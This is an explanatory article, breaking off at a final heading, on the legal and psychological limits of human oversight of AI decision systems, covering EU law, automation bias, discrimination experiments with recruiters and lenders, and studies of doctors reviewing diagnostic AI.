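# Legal and philosophical problems with human oversight as a safeguard against AI harm

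## What human oversight is and what it is meant to achieve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop what an AI system decides or recommends, at the time it does so. Public bodies and companies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or an unemployment benefit, and how long an offender stays in prison. Many laws allow this only if a person takes part. That person, the overseer, may be a caseworker, a doctor, a judge, a recruiter or the safety driver in a test car. An override is an overseer's decision to depart from the system's output. A survey by the scholar Ben Green found over forty government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how American and European law handles such arrangements.

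Lawmakers understandably favour human oversight because people and machines have different strengths. Machines do repetitive work quickly and treat like cases alike, while people cope better with unusual cases, so combining them should give the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They object that a person and a machine together form a new system with its own faults. Handovers go wrong, displays mislead, and operators lose skills they no longer practise. How far this objection applies depends on where in the process the overseer acts and what the overseer is meant to do.

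### Where the overseer stands

In the strictest form of human oversight, nothing happens until a person approves it. For example, a caseworker reads a recommendation to stop a benefit, and the payments continue unless she confirms it. Engineers call this person "in the loop". A person "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and steps in if something looks wrong, as a safety driver does. People can also oversee a system without reviewing individual decisions. A head of department can set the system's aims, decide how many false alarms are tolerable, check the totals every quarter and withdraw the system if they are bad.

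These jobs fail in different ways. The caseworker has each decision in front of her but may stop reading them if there are hundreds a day. The safety driver must notice that a decision is needed, perhaps within a second or two. The head of department can see patterns that no single file would reveal, such as most of the refused applicants living in one district, but cannot help an applicant at the moment the system wrongly refuses them. Strictly, reviewing totals falls outside the definition of human oversight given above because it does not happen at the time of the decision. It is part of institutional oversight, which is control over whether and how an organisation uses a system.

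Writers disagree about who counts as "in the loop". Crootof and colleagues include anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, which takes in many people whom others would place "on" the loop. In their hiring example, software rejects some applicants after scanning their CVs and video answers. If nobody reviews the rejections, people are "off the loop", but a recruiter who can change or approve an individual rejection is in it, even if they do this badly or don't try. Other writers reserve the phrase for "meaningful" involvement. Crootof and colleagues deliberately left that word out because laws so often put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do what lawmakers expect of them.

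### Two ways to write it into law

The law can forbid certain decisions in which no person takes a real part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The restriction covers a lender that lets software turn people down outright, but not one whose staff actually decide. Because an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a person, it matters a great deal whether that person actually decides.

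The other technique is to require human oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, the company that develops a high-risk AI system (one for a use that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or fundamental rights) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Adding a person is part of complying with this duty, not a way to avoid it. The difficulty is then to specify what that person must know and be able to do.

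Law can also encourage companies to keep people in automated processes without requiring it. Crootof and colleagues note that makers of software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid a costly approval process if they design the product to keep a doctor involved. Liability rules can have a similar effect. If courts tend to blame whoever held the wheel at the moment of impact, a maker of automated cars has a reason to design them to return control to the driver in an emergency, when the driver is least able to take over.

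### What the overseer is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of oversight and fairness under the AI Act, uses three: reducing bias and error, making someone accountable, and bringing empathy into the decision. The lists overlap, and most of what lawmakers hope oversight will achieve falls under five purposes.

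The most familiar purpose of human oversight is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No official reviewed these cases, and an audit later found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. This is some evidence that review helps, though the error rate was still high and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Correction can also mean adapting a sound general rule to an unusual person. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can discount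 the estimate. Overseers may also have to correct for bias, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men.

A separate task of oversight is giving reasons for decisions. People who know why they were refused parole or fired can accept the decision or decide how to fight it. Many AI systems supply no reason that would satisfy them, and some work in ways their own designers cannot explain. An overseer can put reasons into words, but unless she understands how the system reached its output, she is making up a justification afterwards.

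Human oversight is also meant to show respect for the person. Some European lawyers hold that using a machine to decide something important about people treats them as objects, whatever the result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this view. In the strong version, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. In the weaker version, that presence matters because the human does something useful, such as listening to the applicant's side or taking account of circumstances. Crootof and colleagues find the weaker version more palatable, and it is easier to test. It also fits the empathy that Corrêa and colleagues describe. In their example, an employee misses deadlines after a death in the family. Software that measures output marks the employee as underperforming, whereas a manager might allow more time.

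An overseer may also be there to bear responsibility. A court cannot make an AI system compensate anyone, and the prospect of paying does not deter it, so the law needs a person or an organisation to hold liable. Crootof and colleagues accept that an overseer can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An overseer without these is what other writers have called a "liability sponge". American road safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, gave up control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but unable to do anything.

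The least obvious purpose of human oversight is to slow a process down. In high-frequency trading, for example, algorithms buy and sell far faster than anyone can follow. If the danger lies in that speed, requiring a person to approve every trade would reduce the danger even if the person approved every one.

The remaining roles on the list serve different purposes. A pilot who takes over when the autopilot fails makes the system more resilient, and a clerk who types a customer's answers into a program acts as the interface between them. Some overseers are there to protect jobs. Others are there only to show that someone has done something about the risk, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many overseers today are of this kind.

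### One loan refusal

An invented case shows how much these purposes differ. A self-employed electrician asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank's scoring system recommends refusal because his income fell last spring and his record shows an unpaid debt. In fact, he paid off the debt two years ago, and his income fell because he was in hospital. A loan officer must confirm any refusal before the bank sends it.

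Suppose the officer corrects the mistake about the debt, finds that the score remains too low, and sends the standard letter. The electrician still does not learn why the bank refused him, and the hospital never came up because nobody asked about last spring.

Suppose instead that she telephones him, hears him out and explains exactly which figures counted against him, though the bank's rules don't let her change the result. He is well placed to complain, but the decision is still wrong.

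A bank employee might confirm an AI system's refusal of an application in four seconds, as one of two hundred refusals that morning, and her name goes on the file. If the applicant sues, the bank can point to her as the person who decided. It is hard to name anything else she contributed. If the file had first sat on her desk for a week, her review would also have delayed the decision without benefiting anyone.

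A person took part in each of these refusals, so a rule that requires only human involvement would treat them all the same. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the overseer's purpose and match the overseer's powers to it. An overseer meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. One meant to give reasons needs insight into how the system reached its output, but not the power to alter it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. These purposes can also conflict. A human judge might sentence less accurately than a program but still be worth keeping for the defendant's dignity, though Crootof and colleagues consider that trade-off debatable.

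### Relying on the machine too much, or too little

Even an overseer with a clear purpose and full powers has to decide when to trust the system. Much of what researchers know about this comes from work that began in aviation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on which duties people should keep in air navigation and traffic control, and it started a line of research on how to divide work between people and machines. Over the following decades the aviation industry automated more of the cockpit, partly because investigators had traced many accidents to human error. By the 1990s psychologists working with NASA were finding that this automation also led to new kinds of errors.

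*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes automation bias as a mental shortcut in which people use a machine's signals as a "heuristic replacement" for watching and checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to AI and defines it more simply as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in plain view.

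The psychologist Skitka measured both in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. She had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

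Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for those without it. The experiment is therefore a poor argument against automated aids, though it does count against the narrower belief that a person working with a good aid will catch the aid's mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design.

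In a second experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students in pairs, told some that they must verify every instruction, and showed others the word "Verify" on the screen. None of this reduced either kind of error. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching made no difference to the problems they overlooked.

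Trained pilots made such errors too, not only students with a joystick. Mosier and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights and found that making them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis of the data. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a problem for any court that relies on an overseer's own account of how carefully he looked.

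Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject or ignore a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions, often after seeing the system make a mistake. The term comes from research on forecasting rather than aviation. Corrêa and colleagues call much the same tendency under-reliance and attribute it to people's confidence in their own judgment. Because both tendencies exist, the number of overrides alone is weak evidence of how good the oversight is. An overseer may never override the system because they are inattentive or because the system is very good, and constant overrides may correct errors or add them.

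Much of the debate over human oversight is about whether overseers catch the errors that matter and whether a court can distinguish someone who reviews a decision from someone who only signs it. Effective oversight would not settle the question of rights, because a person may have a claim to reasons, a hearing or a human judge even when the machine was correct. Oversight also raises the question of who is responsible when an overseer misses something and another person is harmed. It could be the overseer, the organisation that assigned the task, or the company that built the system.

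## Recruiters and lenders checking a biased AI

Discrimination is harder for an overseer to correct than a wrong instruction in a cockpit. Skitka's students could check the computer against gauges that were always right. A recruiter who suspects that an AI system undervalues women has only her own judgment of the candidates to check it against, and that judgment may be biased too. She also rarely finds out how the people she rejected would have done, whereas a doctor may learn from a later test that a diagnosis was wrong.

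In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination under these conditions. The subjects were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, about half in Germany and half in Italy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

### Hiring people to add numbers

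The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring half of the experiment, the applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. For the lending half, they decided how much they would return to the lender from a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that grew to 300 points once they received it. They could return any amount, including nothing, and returned 108 points on average.

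The team then trained AI models to predict who would add well or repay well. For each task it built a "generic" model, which used the applicant's gender and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not. The generic models graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The fair models used only age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence that stood in for an interview. Income and education can still reflect gender or nationality, so these models were fair only in a narrow sense. They were also less accurate, at 84.5 percent compared with about 91 percent for the generic models.

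Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A control group of 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Each applicant got a grade for each characteristic and one overall, from a double minus to a double plus, so someone using the generic model might see a plus next to "Male" and a minus next to "Female". The researchers also told the people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most overseers in a real bank get.

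### Little better than a coin toss

The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the fair and generic models equally often, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair one more.

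The professionals who used the fair model also rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one. How much the professionals said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. Their own accounts would be as poor a guide for a court as those of Mosier's pilots.

Bankers got back less by ignoring the AI's advice. Those who decided alone picked borrowers who repaid about 109 points, no better than a random choice, and having an AI did not improve this. If bankers had always followed the generic model, they would have got back 120 points, or 115 with the fair model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

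The overseers departed from the biased system nearly half the time, but these departures were not aimed at the bias, so their frequency is not reassuring.

### What happened to women and to Italians

The professionals had biases of their own. When the researchers asked them, before they made any choices, which characteristics mattered to them, only 17 percent called gender irrelevant, and slightly more than half said they preferred men. Yet when they decided without an AI, both male and female professionals tended to choose women over otherwise similar men.

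This tendency disappeared with the fair model. Choices also shifted towards men with the generic model, but the team's two publications differ on how far. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that a bias against men turned into a bias against women. In the main analysis of the full report, they write that the generic model reduced the bias against men, and they describe a reversal only among male professionals. In either case, the system was built to favour men and the people using it leaned towards women, so if the two biases partly cancelled out, it was by luck.

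The generic model's biased advice made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues report that this change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. Later in the same report, however, they describe a larger change among German professionals, so the comparison deserves some caution. German professionals were already biased against Italians, and the fair model's advice did not change that.

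### Selective adherence

People can also follow a system's advice when it agrees with their own preferences or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a short account of Busuioc's research, distinguishes it from automation bias.

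Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments. In the first, ordinary citizens judged teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment, also with ordinary citizens, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made it. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find this selective adherence.

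The two tendencies harm different people. Suppose a system wrongly predicts that two teachers will perform badly, one from the majority and one from a minority. An overseer with automation bias accepts both predictions. A selective overseer rechecks the majority teacher's file and finds the mistake, but accepts the prediction about the minority teacher because it sounds plausible to her. Her review halves the number of errors, so it would look successful if measured only by accuracy, but it introduces discrimination that the system's output did not contain.

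The Joint Research Centre's data give only limited evidence of selective adherence, which would mean that professionals gave advice extra weight when it was welcome. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own, but this can happen without selective adherence. A recruiter who always prefers Germans will agree with a system that favours Germans even if she never reads its grades. The best sign of selective adherence is that the generic model, which favoured men, influenced male professionals more than female ones. In general, though, people's stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair model, with the generic model and with no AI. They seem to have added their own preferences to whatever the system recommended, which is enough to defeat oversight even if they gave welcome advice no extra weight.

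The same result eases a subtler worry, which Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan, that a fair and accurate system might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a recruiter hires a woman only if she beats the man by at least two points. The woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. An accurate system shows him the one-point gap, so he hires the man. Without the system he has to guess, and if he puts her at 8 and the man at 5, he hires the woman. The researchers looked for this effect and did not find it, but people barely followed the system, so the test was weak.

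### Why a reviewer is a poor defence

Human oversight under the EU AI Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. An overseer can remove a system's discrimination only if she does not share its bias, notices it and is willing to act against it. If she shares the bias, the system's advice will look sensible to her. Her power to reach a different result makes her involvement meaningful, but it also lets her introduce discrimination if she departs from a fair system because of a preference of her own.

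An employer accused of discrimination should therefore gain little from showing that a person reviewed each recommendation. The Italian applicant has lost the job whether the bias came from the software, the recruiter or both. Testing the software before use is not enough either. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to test the decisions made after people have intervened, and to review overrides for bias. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), part of a briefing series from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls it a mistaken assumption that human oversight can help address a system's shortcomings. That goes too far as a general rule, since some overseers do catch some errors, but it is a fair warning to anyone who plans to install a biased system and rely on staff to fix it.

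The AI Act names automation bias but not selective adherence. This omission is a problem because a warning against trusting AI too much does not help with an overseer who distrusts it only when it recommends Italians.

An overseer may also notice the discrimination and let it pass. The researchers interviewed thirteen of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI systems. They generally put the employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and one remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Findings from thirteen volunteers cannot be generalised to either profession. Still, the law makes employees responsible for oversight, and an employee who overrides a profitable but discriminatory recommendation needs some assurance that her manager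 will back her.

### How far the results carry

The choices in the experiment had real consequences. The applicants were real people who earned extra money only if a professional chose them, and most of the professionals earned a bonus that depended on how well their choice performed. But the sums were small, averaging about €6 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers, and nobody lost a job or a home. Recruiters also don't normally hire people to add numbers, and they usually read a CV and meet the candidate before choosing. No manager or colleague was watching, and the professionals had no company rules on when to override the AI. The researchers asked them at the start whether they preferred men or women, which may have suggested that such a preference was acceptable. The generic model also offered the better financial return, so professionals who used it had a small incentive to discriminate.

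Two later studies of hiring show how much depends on the setting. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. The study found automation bias but little sign of selective adherence, because people followed the AI whether its recommendations fitted common American stereotypes or reversed them, and their own beliefs about race and status made no difference.

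Differences in design probably explain part of the contrast with the European experiment. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates about equally qualified and allowed four minutes for each round, so people had little reason to disagree with the advice and not much time to look for one. The European professionals had just listed their own preferences and were choosing between applicants who differed in several ways.

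The most favourable evidence for oversight comes from real recruiting. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where software suggests candidates from a database of CVs. They divided the chance that a woman in the database is selected by the chance that a man is, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If the recruiters had contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the suggested candidates they actually contacted, it was 0.79, so their review closed a little under a third of the gap. Recruiters who searched without using the suggestions reached 0.81. Those who looked at the suggestions first and then searched reached 0.88 among the candidates they found themselves.

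The recruiters in Kaya and Bogers's study chose for each vacancy whether to look at the suggestions, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies may have differed between methods. The ratio also compares all the women in the database with all the men, regardless of qualifications, and part of the gap must arise because few Danish electricians are women. Even so, the recruiters' choices were less biased than the software's list, which is hard to reconcile with the view that overseers never reduce bias.

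Unlike the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. This may matter a good deal, because recruiters cannot easily favour a group they cannot see. For the same reason, the company stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021. That made monitoring harder, because Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names before they could measure any bias.

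### Would training and clear rules help?

Defenders of oversight can reply that the European professionals had no training for the task and no rules about when to override, and that overseers with both would do better. Experience alone does not seem to be enough. About 44 percent of the professionals had worked in their field for more than five years, and Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no difference to their participants' choices.

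The evidence that training helps is suggestive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets changed their answers in response to advice much less often, and they paid more attention to signs of how well tested the source was than to whether it was a person or an AI. Training may explain this, though the researchers did not test the cause, and a person who rarely changes her mind is not necessarily less prejudiced. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc make a plausible guess, after the fact, that the civil servants they studied avoided selective adherence because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had alerted them to the danger.

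In the most direct test, Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that employers use in training on unconscious bias. This could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13 percent. The gain is useful for such a short exercise, but participants chose candidates soon afterwards, whereas a recruiter may go months between training sessions.

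Rules for overrides are harder to write than the reply implies. The professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed asked for clearer guidance on overrides, and Gaudeul and colleagues raise the possibility of basing overrides on things that only a person can judge. The professionals' main example was how a candidate comes across in an interview, but the researchers point out that bias is likely to develop in interviews. Under such a rule, a recruiter who does not want to hire an Italian can justify an override by writing that the candidate interviewed badly.

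## Doctors checking a diagnostic AI

Mistakes are easier to identify in medicine than in hiring. An operation or a panel of specialists can often establish what a scan showed, so researchers can count how many of an AI's errors doctors catch and how many new ones they introduce. Regulators seem to expect doctors to catch more errors than they introduce. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

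### A system that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system begins to fail. In this randomised study, 48 physicians listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but had in fact set its answers by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

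In the first block, the physicians classified 81.5 percent of the sounds correctly, below the AI's 90 percent. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI's 60 and 50 percent, but worse than physicians did on the same recordings before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, they got 58.3 percent right. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

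Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. The physicians' average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of successful oversight. The first requires the doctor and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires only that they do no worse than the doctor alone. The physicians failed the first test while the AI was working well and the second after it started failing.

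A real system would probably not collapse within 40 patients, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient and ask about symptoms. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. But a real malfunction may be subtler than this one, and a busy doctor has less attention to give it.

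### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to make the overseer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's answer then cannot shape her first impression, and she has to think about the case. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them with two simple kinds of AI explanation and found that they can reduce over-reliance. The researchers also expected people to dislike the designs that made them think hardest, which would be an obstacle in a busy hospital.

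Schlicker and colleagues had half of their physicians judge each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, then keep or change their judgment. This did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first ended with 52.1 percent correct, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. The first group's initial judgments in that block were more accurate than their final ones, and no less accurate than their initial judgments at the start, but they changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

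The physicians also became less confident in their first judgments as the experiment went on. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to blame themselves whenever they and the AI disagreed. If so, forming an independent judgment is of little use when overseers assume that they, rather than the AI, are probably wrong. Judging first may still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and it leaves a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them.

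### Errors removed and errors added

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament on 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI's help and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these errors, or 45.5 percent, the clinician had been right without the AI but was wrong with it because the AI was wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer 2026), a paper on liability law, cites the 45.5 percent to show that clinicians lacked the alertness to automation bias that the EU AI Act expects of overseers. The figure can mislead because it is a share of the errors, and the 132 cases make up only 1.65 percent of the readings made with the AI.

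However, the clinicians also corrected 833 wrong answers with the AI's help, and their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. Automation bias accounts for a large share of the remaining errors partly because there were so few. More worryingly, none of the 20 clinicians interviewed thought that the AI had misled them.

Relying on a diagnostic AI does much more harm when the system is wrong more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

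Language models help and harm in the same way. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors used DeepSeek-R1 to grade deposits in the arteries of the neck. Their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but in 33 of 800 readings they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Doctors also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists looked for a dangerously narrowed heart valve on 200 ultrasound scans. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and they kept making these errors even when the AI gave them the correct diagnosis.

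The knee researchers proposed hiding the AI's answer on the scans where it was most likely to mislead. Using existing data rather than a new trial, they estimated that doing so on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7 percent of the misled readings and lost 3.2 percent of the corrections. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6 percent. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explore the same strategy in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, using a second model to choose which predictions to withhold.

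### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In the largest of these experiments, good advice from an AI made no difference on average. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

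The AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was unsure.

More information should not make an ideally rational person's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues compare them with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

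final log-odds = own log-odds + b × the weight of the AI's evidence

For the ideal radiologist, b is 1, and she counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The real radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so b was below 1. They also treated all of it as new, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

For example, suppose half of such patients have a disease. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60 percent. The AI's estimate is also 60 percent, based on the same shadow. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and gets 69 percent. She should stay at 60 percent, because she has learned nothing new about the patient.

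Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's advice. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' recommendation. Another approach, which Moehring suggests in an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, is to train AI systems on information that doctors are not already using.

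Differences in clinicians' training help explain the contrast with the knee study. Most of the improvement there came from clinicians without specialist training in sports injuries, whose accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 percent. The specialists had little room to improve, and their accuracy rose from 96.5 to 98.2 percent.

### The break-even rule

If the AI is usually right, when is a doctor justified in overriding it? Some simple arithmetic sets a minimum standard. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Without her, the error rate is e. With her, it is the errors she misses, e(1 − h), plus the errors she creates, f(1 − e). Oversight therefore reduces errors only if

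h·e > f·(1 − e), which is the same as h/f > (1 − e)/e.

A doctor who checks a diagnostic AI can add more errors than she corrects, even if she rarely overrides a correct answer. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A doctor who catches 40 percent of them corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly overrides 3 percent of the 950 correct answers, she adds 28.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5.

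At this error rate, she has to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one for her overrides to fix as many errors as they introduce. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the required ratio rises to 99. A doctor who still catches 40 percent of errors can then override only about four in a thousand correct answers without making the results worse. If she keeps overriding right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, 1,000 cases will end with nearly 36 errors instead of the AI's 10.

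The rule assumes there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. It also counts every error equally and assumes the doctor is no better at catching serious errors than trivial ones. Finally, it compares the doctor-AI pair with the AI alone, which is the first of Schlicker and colleagues' two tests. A patient whose hospital would otherwise have used no AI may care more about the second test.

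Overseers can meet this standard. The knee study's breakdown of its readings implies that the AI was wrong in 9.1 percent of them. By the same breakdown, clinicians using the AI gave the right answer in about 67 percent of the cases it got wrong, and a wrong answer in only about 0.7 percent of the cases it got right. The ratio of those two percentages is close to 100, and 10 would have been enough. The final error rate was 3.6 percent. The physicians in the heart-sound study did not meet the standard in the first block. Their accuracy was 81.5 percent and the AI's was 90, so they must have rejected at least 9 percent of its correct answers.

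### Should the doctor simply defer?

A doctor can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to trust her own disagreement with the AI. In the example with 1,000 cases, she overrides the AI 48.5 times and is right in 20 of them, or 41 percent. So when she thinks the AI is wrong, she is more likely to be wrong herself. If she knows this, she seems to have a good reason to accept the AI's answer even when it looks wrong to her. But if she always accepts it, she corrects no errors, and the hospital could save money by dropping her review.

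This argument for deference is strongest when the doctor has only her general record and the AI's to go on. In practice, her reasons for disagreeing vary. A vague feeling that a scan looks odd may deserve little weight, but she should certainly override the AI if she sees that someone has loaded the wrong patient's scan. She can meet the break-even standard by overriding only when she has evidence like the wrong scan. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly describe oversight as a problem of signal detection, in which the overseer has to tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

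The argument also assumes that she knows the AI's error rate. The physicians in the heart-sound study thought it was 4 percent, which would require a ratio of 24 to justify overruling the AI. By the second block the actual rate was 40 percent, and a ratio of 1.5 would have been enough. A physician who deferred because of the published figure would have kept following the AI throughout the failure that an overseer is supposed to catch. Deference is therefore reasonable only if somebody else keeps checking the error rate. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to do this than a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

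An overall error rate can mislead even when it is accurate, because the AI may be excellent with typical patients and poor with unusual ones. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants. Seeing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but seeing its overall accuracy did not.

### What the rule leaves out

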